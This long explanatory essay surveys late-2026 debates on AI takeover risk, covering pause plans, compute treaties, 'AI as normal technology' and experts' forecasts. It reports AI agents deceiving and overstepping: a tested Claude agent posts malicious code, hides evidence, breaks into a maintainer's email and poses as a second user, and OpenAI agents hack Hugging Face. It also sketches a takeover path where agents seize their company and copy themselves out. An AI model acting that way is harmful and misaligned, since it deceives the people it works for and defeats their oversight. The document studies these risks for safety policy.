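| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
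| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland had little confidence in the exact numbers but was confident that Plan A was substantially better than B, C or D. The main risk in Plan B is war. The writers also worry that a government might carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown.

Lifland and Greenblatt rank the plans in the same order but disagree widely about how dangerous they are. Lifland estimates a 28% risk of takeover under Plan A, which is higher than Greenblatt's 20% under Plan C. Differences in definition probably explain some of this gap, and the rest presumably comes from different beliefs about how hard alignment is.

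Greenblatt's and Lifland's estimates also lead to different priorities. By Greenblatt's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points, and moving it from D to C lowers the risk by 0.25. By Lifland's, the reductions are 0.47 and 0.15. Working on Plan A therefore reduces risk more than working on Plan C unless shifting a point to A takes more than about one and a half times as much effort as shifting one to C, by Greenblatt's estimates, or about three times as much, by Lifland's.

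Takeoff is only about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet the chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Most of that difference has to come from what developers do with the time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, likewise argues that a slowdown should aim more at increasing safety effort and developers' ability to pay the extra costs of safe AI than at gaining extra months. For example, if an AI whose reasoning people can read needed ten times as much computing power as one whose reasoning they cannot read, a company in a close race could not afford it.

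The table leaves out Plan S, an indefinite halt to work on more capable AI. Kokotajlo objects to a halt mainly because he thinks it would not last. He also worries that a hidden project would slowly overtake a world that had stopped, whereas under Plan A the legal projects can go just fast enough to stay ahead. He might prefer Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep such a deal for decades.

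As an illustration, an agreement with a constant 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1%, those figures are 90% and 61%. Someone who expects the lower risk has a much better reason to support a long halt.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project tests policies through "scenario scrutiny", in which someone with a proposal tries to write a detailed, plausible story where it succeeds. The group thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test, because the writer discovers that success is less likely than it seemed or that the policy has unpleasant side effects. The build-up of chips during a slowdown is one such side effect, and the rule about destroying data centres is meant to address it.

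AI 2040 assumes that the American government makes good choices and predicts how China and everyone else would react. AI 2027 instead repeatedly predicted what would happen next and accepted the ending that resulted.

A supplement on the plan's assumptions is meant to separate the writers' recommendations from their predictions, but Kokotajlo regretted that they had not made the distinction clearer. For example, Americans in the story receive far more of the wealth from AI than foreigners do, which the writers thought was realistic but not fair.

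The scenario assumes that governments adopt the plan, so it can show what might happen if they did but not how likely they are to do so. Tabletop exercises offer a rough check on what might follow adoption. The group has run about 100, of which about ten began with the US and China already agreeing in principle to something like Plan A. Those went much better on average than the others.

About two of the games suggest how a delay could be wasted. In these, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. Few researchers could work with the AI systems, so alignment hardly advanced for several years. Then a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

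### Easy, hard or early

Plan A prevents few takeovers if alignment is easy. Kokotajlo argues that it would be worth adopting anyway, because it makes a dictatorship less likely. A slow takeoff makes a lead over rivals less valuable, and published training methods would make it harder for a company's head or a president to give AI systems secret loyalties. These benefits hold however difficult alignment is, provided governments don't abuse the powers they gain over AI companies.

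Governments could also end the pause early if alignment turned out to be easy. They would first have to make sure the AI wasn't hiding its faults, which is one reason Kokotajlo wants years rather than months.

If ten years of work is not enough, the pause can continue, but each extra year adds to the risk that the deal will collapse. Larsen estimates that a takeoff with a tenth of the computing power would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for increases, ten times the computing power would shorten a one-year takeoff to two months. The researcher Tom Davidson has called the extra chips "dry tinder" for this reason.

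Destroying the chips would solve the problem if both countries went through with it. Another version of the plan would limit computing power from the start and focus less on algorithms. Larsen thinks this version would be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo is sympathetic but worries that new algorithms bring new risks of misalignment and that a shortage of chips would make it harder to use safer but less efficient designs.

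Ten years might also be long enough for an approach that does not depend on aligning a superintelligence. One option in the roadmap is to copy human minds into computers, so that people could think as fast as AI without relying on its judgement. The roadmap's very tentative guess is that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget. It calls the idea almost hopeless under Plan C.

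An early takeoff is a more immediate problem. In July 2026, Kokotajlo gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, which is just before the deal in the story. By November, the group's forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. If an Automated Coder arrives by mid-2027 and takeoff lasts a year, as in Plan D, AI capable of taking over will exist by mid-2028. Lifland's estimates assume the US starts in early 2029, so they do not apply to that case.

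Plan A eventually permits AI as good as top human experts, so an AI that can automate research does not in itself rule the plan out. The governments would need controls in place before AI passed that level, and they might have only months. The roadmap's preparation phase ends roughly when AI makes research labour three times as productive. If Cotra's rough figure of ten times for November 2026 is right, that phase is already over at Anthropic.

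A government could begin sooner than the one in the story. According to Kokotajlo, inspectors could go to data centres today and confirm that the machines are off. This needs no new technology, but the chips would earn no money until transparent data centres were ready, which he thinks would take 6 to 18 months with a crash programme.

He also now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because a breakthrough might come while the two countries were still negotiating. He expects this to slow China too, since much of its progress builds on American work. One of his proposals would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. The group published tentative ideas for domestic regulation in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee the next month.

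### Objections

Buteau points out in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that verification would require inspectors not only to count chips but also to prove continuously, in many countries, that a data centre was running only permitted work and not training a new model. Kokotajlo replies that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large facilities that are hard to hide. He estimates that developing and making the first monitoring devices would cost less than $10 billion, and that the devices would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Nobody has tried such a system on this scale.

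A reader of the plan noted that publishing research is to some extent the opposite of securing it against hackers, and that it cannot be undone. The writers accept that algorithms will spread. They expect companies to put less effort into finding new ones if they cannot keep them secret, but academics who want to publish their discoveries would have the same incentive as before.

Hidden projects are a danger because inspectors miss some chips, 1.5% of the total according to Alexander. If Larsen's rule holds for a 67-fold reduction in chips, a takeoff that would last a year with all the chips would last about 26 years with only the hidden ones, or 10 to 44 years across his interval. That fits the group's estimate of more than a decade. But a hidden project could go faster by copying published research, and Larsen says the team's members had different intuitions about this part of the model.

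A much more efficient design could also make the calculation irrelevant. In the online discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one participant replied that such leaps have been rare at low levels of computing power, and that Plan A does not obviously make them more likely. That is a fair reply about any one year, but it is less reassuring over a decade in which millions of expert-level AI systems are at work.

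People would also lose some of the benefits of superintelligence, or get them later. Alexander replies that Plan A is slow only compared with an uncontrolled takeoff. In the story, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and he expects a cure for cancer by 2035. These figures come from the writers' economic model, which Larsen describes as "relatively scrappy", and mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3% a year. Some people would also still die of other diseases during the wait, and Bostrom's model counts those deaths.

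The most common complaint is that the plan requires too many unlikely things to happen. Kokotajlo agrees that a major deal with China and a serious slowdown by the companies are both unlikely, and he thinks full research transparency is probably the least likely part. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. He thinks the most likely cause would be a regulator approving a dangerous AI by mistake, probably in the first years, when regulators have the least experience.

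One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the story left out a more likely political response, in which the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence to private companies.

Mowshowitz answers that people who think the plan cannot happen should work on an alternative. Even a small increase in the plan's odds would help. On Lifland's numbers, raising the chance of Plan A from 5% to 10%, at the expense of Plan D, would lower the risk of takeover by more than two percentage points. Because the odds are low, it is also important to know which parts of the plan would be useful alone. Chip tracking and whistleblower protection probably would be. A limit on computing power without transparency may not be, judging by the exercises in which it delayed AI for years but alignment made little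 progress. Larsen has asked for research into politically easier versions, including one in which developers would publish only part of their research.

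## Two positions in which the date matters less

In AI 2040's plans, extra years matter because researchers could use them to make AI safer. The arrival date matters much less in two well-known positions, for opposite reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whether it arrived in 2027 or 2040. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI's effects will take decades to spread, however quickly AI improves, and that people can stay in control of it throughout.

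### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect failure

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begin their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the observation that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. An AI is code running on a computer, but MIRI explains in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* that it violates many assumptions people make about human inventions. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line in ordinary software, but nobody knows which of these numbers to change to correct a model's goals.

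Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour while the training lasts. The book compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting sex and sweet food, which used to go along with having descendants. Once they had the technology, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. A superintelligence would have far more options than the systems its developers had tested, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect its goals to diverge from the intended ones in a similar way. It might kill people without hating them, either to stop them building a rival AI or as a side effect of using the world for something else.

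The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because breeders, like AI developers, choose what to select for. Breeders who wanted gentle dogs mostly got them. That weakens the comparison with evolution. But breeders can also see how each litter turns out and try again, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers will eventually lose that chance.

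Developers have to align an AI before it can kill everyone or resist correction. The alignment has to hold afterwards, in conditions nobody could test in advance. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung that is. People can learn from failures on the lower rungs, but not from one at the top.

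Yudkowsky is this pessimistic even though his standard for safety is low. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one decisive engineering task if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought almost all the difficulty lay in getting the chance of killing everyone below near certainty, and that getting it from there to below 5% would probably take only slightly more effort.

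In the two-date model, such a person thinks alignment is very unlikely to be ready in any year when AI might arrive, so a later arrival hardly helps. But if Yudkowsky is right about where the difficulty lies, readiness would stay near zero until researchers found what they were missing, and then rise steeply.

### A halt with no end date

An accidental delay does little good on this view, because developers are still working towards superintelligence and alignment is much further from completion. If 60 years of alignment work remain, a five-year delay still leaves 55. A halt, by contrast, stops the dangerous work while alignment research continues for as long as it needs to. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares regard policies short of a global, verified halt as basically irrelevant.

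MIRI credits its Technical Governance Team with helping to draft the treaty that accompanies the book. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on that team presented a detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Under the proposal, a coalition led by the US and China would limit both the size of training runs and research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

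The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, but smaller ones would not. The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

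The ban on research is the most controversial part. The team included it because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a capable model. By a rough calculation, sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The team cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After five years at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about six days. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The team thinks a research ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, though monitoring what researchers work on is much more intrusive than counting chips.

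Scher and colleagues expect that a US pause without China would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. They think a five-year global pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, so they designed their proposed agreement to last for decades if necessary. AI 2040's plan, by contrast, relies on AI to do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because the first AI systems able to help may not be good enough to solve alignment, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use.

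Their case for a halt requires much less pessimism than the book's. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power over risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed could therefore still support the agreement, but would have to weigh the benefits people would forgo and the danger that governments would abuse their new powers over computing and research.

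Even if the arrival date matters little for whether alignment will be ready, it still affects whether a halt can work. The team thought its measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately. But once someone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research, limiting new training is not enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that this point is close or has already passed.

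### Is there one threshold?

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* raises probably the most important objection to the book. Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. The omission would make sense if AI had a single threshold beyond which any failure was fatal, but experience with AI so far does not suggest one. If systems improve gradually, developers can observe failures at each level and use what they learn at the next.

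Christiano accepts that people may have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he argues that this does not rule out learning from earlier tries.

One reply is that gradual progress still leads to a first system that could take over with near certainty. Before then, a weaker AI might make a risky attempt, perhaps because it expected a more capable rival to appear. That would warn people, but it would not recreate the situation in which an AI knows it can win. In that situation, an AI that had behaved well because misbehaviour would fail might behave differently.

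The reply shows that some conditions will be new, but not that methods developed earlier will fail in them. Spacecraft engineers also face conditions they cannot fully reproduce on the ground, and they often succeed because they understand the physics well enough to predict the results. Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty therefore depends on their belief that nobody has comparable knowledge of AI or will get it soon. That belief is plausible for today's methods but much less certain when they extend it over decades of research.

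### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) came out twelve days after AI 2027. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that it will change society the way earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

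They separate AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Each moves at its own speed. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divided adoption into two stages and illustrated all four with software:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Research |
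| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | Making the product useful and reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals use AI to make simple apps | People have to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Software becomes extremely personalised | Organisations and laws have to change |

The last stage is the main reason they expect the large effects to take decades. A better model can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, but releasing it does not reorganise a hospital or change who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gave the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

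They also distinguish between having access to AI and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Coding agents such as Claude Code have spread much faster, which suggests that people can adopt a tool quickly when they can easily try it and check its work.

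Because the delay comes after invention, their forecast changes little if AI reaches some level of ability a few years earlier or later. They wrote that disappointment with GPT-5 should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of it.

### Control without solving alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is largely separate from their argument about adoption, so someone can accept one without the other. They think people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so requires no scientific breakthrough and doesn't seem particularly hard. The methods they propose come from ordinary safety engineering and computer security. Operators can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor its actions, and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong.

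They also expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. An AI that took instructions so literally that it caused disasters would do so in small jobs first, and nobody would then put it in charge of a factory. This argument works well for clumsy systems but less well for one like Agent-4, which behaves properly in small jobs because it is waiting for a bigger one.

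They doubt that developers can make a model safe in advance for every use, since harm often depends on information the model doesn't have. A fraudulent email may read just like a legitimate one, so email filters and web browsers can often provide better protection than the model that wrote it. For catastrophic risks, they favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from unforeseen harm. They oppose drastic measures to guard against superintelligence because they think these would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone else less prepared.

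Narayanan also has a political objection to relying on alignment. Some people imagine a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people, and they hope alignment will make it safe. He thinks such a future would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the AI were aligned, and that people should use policy to prevent it.

### Their response to the progress of 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little or no human help. Their position had changed by the following summer. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) discussed what would follow if a company achieved it within a year. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI's capabilities to continue improving quickly,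 but still thought its effects would come only as fast as people and organisations changed.

Their claims about capability have therefore moved more than their claims about adoption:

| Claim | What it concerns | What they said in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is far from automating AI research | Capability | They take the possibility seriously, but AI agents still fail at open-ended research |
| Higher scores do not make agents dependable | Capability | Accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while reliability rose by 5–10 percentage points |
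| AI will not far surpass people at most tasks | Capability | Many tasks have limits that people have nearly reached, and AI makes people more capable too |
| Large economic effects will take decades | Adoption | No change |
| Automating coding will not make software engineers unnecessary | Adoption | No change; writing code was never the main bottleneck |

The finding about reliability helps explain why some companies have struggled to use capable agents. Most benchmarks give the same score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and one that has a 30% chance of failing on any task. A company can give the first agent the tasks it succeeds on and keep the rest, but the second is nearly useless without supervision.

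Narayanan also estimated that coding and debugging had been only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing and maintaining it, and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish 1.5 times as fast. This is a good argument against expecting a tenfold gain from AI that only codes, but it does not apply to AI that can also do the other two-thirds of the work.

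To test whether AI can do research on its own, Narayanan's group gave each agent a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents could not look up the answer, and those researchers could judge the results. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. That is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because AI can greatly speed up research that people still direct. But the test only measured what agents could do when it was run. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, based on its recent progress on tasks with checkable answers.

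Narayanan claims more broadly that self-improvement, humanlike intelligence, large economic effects and superintelligence are separate kinds of progress, and that none guarantees the others. For instance, a company might use AI to make its models faster and cheaper without making them more creative. Even a superintelligence that designed a cancer drug would have to wait for clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

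### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft. The statement lists eleven points of agreement, many of which depend on its definition of "strong AGI". The term refers to AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can do, but faster and more cheaply.

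All five agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed. When AI automated one task, people would move to another, and the tasks it couldn't yet do would limit overall progress. The *AI 2027* team added that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if it took a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all.

They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. But they do not think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. If it arrived gradually that way, their framework might remain useful.

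The five agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI systems would remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. They wanted people to treat every AI as possibly misaligned and to develop controls that work even if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such controls enough to manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* authors agree for weaker systems but expect the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

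The two groups can agree on practical matters without agreeing on a timeline. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also oppose letting current AI control critical systems on its own, and they think rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

The agreement on dates has lasted less well. All five expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would look much the same early that year. The three who co-wrote *AI 2027* agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI of about that level to arrive considerably sooner.

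### If AI can remove the bottlenecks

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor point out that past technologies spread slowly because people had to do the adapting. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human ability. Such an AI could redesign a company's work, train its staff and manage other AI systems. Someone could also start a new company without the old one's habits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that effects that are gradual at first need not stay gradual.

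Narayanan answers that many of the bottlenecks are outside the AI. Regulators can forbid its use, patients' bodies take time to respond to a drug, and no amount of intelligence can predict the weather precisely a year ahead. This is convincing for medicine and other work with physical or legal limits, but less so for software and AI research, where a company can change its own methods without asking anyone.

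Slow adoption also offers less protection against AI takeover than against sudden unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But in *AI 2027*, the crucial events happen inside one company, long before most of the economy has adapted. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while the company was testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better containment, the kind of control they recommend, might have prevented the hack, though it would have had to be in place during development.

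Narayanan has since accepted part of this concern. In September 2026, commenting on Anthropic's data about how much of its research AI had automated, he wrote that people could keep control as long as they remained involved at enough points in the process. He thinks that control could break down under "full" self-improvement, with no human involved, and he called this a better target for regulation than computing power.

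### What would make the date matter

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the arrival date would start to matter if researchers could show that alignment carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. Good behaviour by current models would not be enough, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect systems that cannot yet take over to behave well whether or not their goals are right. Evidence would be more convincing if researchers examined a model's internal workings and repeatedly made correct predictions about how it and a much more capable successor would act in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their proposed halt if researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and there was a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also require controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. If researchers were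 making steady progress towards that standard, each year before superintelligence arrived would improve the odds of a good outcome.

For Narayanan and Kapoor, the date would matter for safety if a company were about to let AI build its own successors without people directing the work. Controls would then need to be in place before that date, however long the rest of the economy took to adapt. The date would matter for the economy if AI began to overcome the obstacles to its own adoption. For example, if hospitals and law firms handed whole jobs to AI within months of a model's release, including the decisions and the dealings with regulators, the economic effects would soon follow the invention.

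## Four readings of the same evidence in November 2026

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, a few weeks after AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic began producing hundreds of mathematical results. By the end of the month, Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and Zvi Mowshowitz had all publicly explained what they expected next. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

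| | Milestone and date | View of alignment | Overall expectation | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down | No current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence | Takeover risk nearer 10% than 1% within a year, and about 50% within three years at full speed | Stop improving training algorithms until security and alignment are in better shape |
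| Kokotajlo | Slightly better than even odds of fully automated AI research in 2027; over 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Probably solvable, but not in time | Misaligned AI probably in control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially | An industry-wide pause, then an international agreement |
| Erdil | About 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | More hopeful than Kokotajlo about how AI will treat people | AI will not kill everyone in the next few years | Too early to pause, but make a serious plan and stop antagonising China |
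| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 | No plan he has seen would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027 | Losing control during 2027 is possible but unlikely | Gain time, and prepare for both early and late arrival |

The comparison is imperfect because Christiano and Erdil may know things from their positions that the public doesn't, and because the evidence grew during the month. The discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil came out a week after Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

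### The dates on one scale

Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 look 13 years apart, but they are dates for different events. Kokotajlo's is for the automation of AI research. Erdil's is for full automation, which presumably includes physical work that even very capable AI might take years to take over. They also gave probabilities for the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put these at around 20% for Erdil and above 50% for Kokotajlo. (In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, which is a slightly lower estimate for a longer period.)

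Erdil therefore gives a fairly high probability to a very early date even though his median is late. He also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

Christiano's warnings attracted the most attention, but his dates are not the earliest. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027, just below the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. His milestone is also more demanding, since he meant AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. Mowshowitz's figure is for a SAR, which is less demanding than either.

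### Christiano's argument for stopping now

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, in a series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quoted Christiano's opening statement that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

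He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim, because the most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below half. Christiano said many deaths were reasonably likely in a takeover, not certain.

His reasoning begins with AI automating AI research. As AI does more of the work, the amount and quality of research labour rise quickly, and progress could accelerate until developers can no longer control what they are building. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that companies' risk assessment was probably not mature enough to notice when this began to go wrong. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarised the route to takeover as a much larger version of the July attack on Hugging Face. In this scenario, a group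 of AI agents gains control of the company that runs it and copies itself to computers outside it. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the government.

Training may explain why the agents would want to. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He and Hinton described it in Toronto as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported Christiano's main example, a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second persona to pose as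 an ordinary user and argue for accepting the code.

The example shows that a current model will deceive people to finish a task. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would seek lasting power, and the people involved found out what had happened. Christiano expects fixes for this kind of cheating, and better ways of grading models' work, to help for the next few generations of AI, but he doubts they will be enough for superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a better method during the intelligence explosion.

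His probabilities fit together reasonably well. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence, multiplied by a 50% chance that the method for controlling it fails, gives about a 17% chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence within a year. Christiano put the risk of takeover at "significantly more than" 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. His lower figure, nearer 10% than 1%, allows for a possible slowdown. The 17% would be too high if AI systems found a better method, or if an uncontrolled system took longer than a year to act.

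Poor security turns this into an argument for stopping immediately. If a company waits until its AI looks dangerous and then pauses, it gives the lead to anyone who can steal the model or the methods behind it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thought better security would take months to build, possibly 6 to 12.

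Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the same twelve months, so a company that continued its research while improving its security might secure itself too late. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their pretraining and reinforcement learning algorithms until their security is adequate, which is narrower than a halt to all AI work. AI 2040 similarly favors adding computing power over inventing algorithms, but it would publish the research, while Christiano wants companies to protect it.

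Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but that condition leaves out Google and the Chinese companies. Better security at those two companies would not stop the others from making the same discoveries themselves.

### What happened to the gradual picture

For years Christiano was the best-known defender of the view that AI would transform the world gradually. In 2018 he expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In their late-2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, an AI that learned to play Atari games, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if its reported results were true.

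Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and mainstream economists still expect about 3%. If superintelligence arrives by late 2027, it will do so without the four years of rapid growth that Christiano once expected to come first. Those years also mattered for safety, because people would have spent them living with AI that was useful but not yet very dangerous.

The rest of Christiano's view has changed much less. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing. METR's evidence does not show a sudden jump either. Progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is compatible with a smooth acceleration, though a smooth acceleration can still be very fast in calendar time.

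A shorter takeoff weakens one of Christiano's reasons for hope, that developers could learn from failures on weaker systems before the first attempt that had to succeed. If each one takes three months to correct, as in the earlier example, an intelligence explosion within a year leaves time for at most four corrections. His pessimism about the next few years can therefore come largely from expecting developers to have less time, without much change in how hard he thinks alignment is.

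### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the intelligence explosion

Patel expected a debate on 27 November, but his guests agreed about more than he had thought they would. Both considered the gap between 20% and 50% fairly small. They said that at either probability the world needs a sensible plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary.

Erdil traced his disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano to the "software-only singularity". In this hypothesis, computing power and the supply of data not generated by AI stay fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to make still better AI. This loop continues for many orders of magnitude before stopping. The world might then get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil did not think the evidence was strong enough to make this likely.

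Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace, while METR found about twice the normal pace. METR also measured a company whose computing power was still growing, so its finding does not directly show what would happen if that growth stopped.

Cotra's simple model of AI research, in which half of normal progress comes from better algorithms, can show how far apart the two figures are. If computing power is fixed, algorithms have to supply all the progress, so they must improve 40 times as fast as usual to reach 20 times the normal pace. The research labour this takes depends on how much labour matters compared with computing power for experiments:

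| Labour's share in algorithmic research | Labour needed, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| Three-quarters | About 140 times |
| Half | 1,600 times |
| One-quarter | About 2.6 million times |

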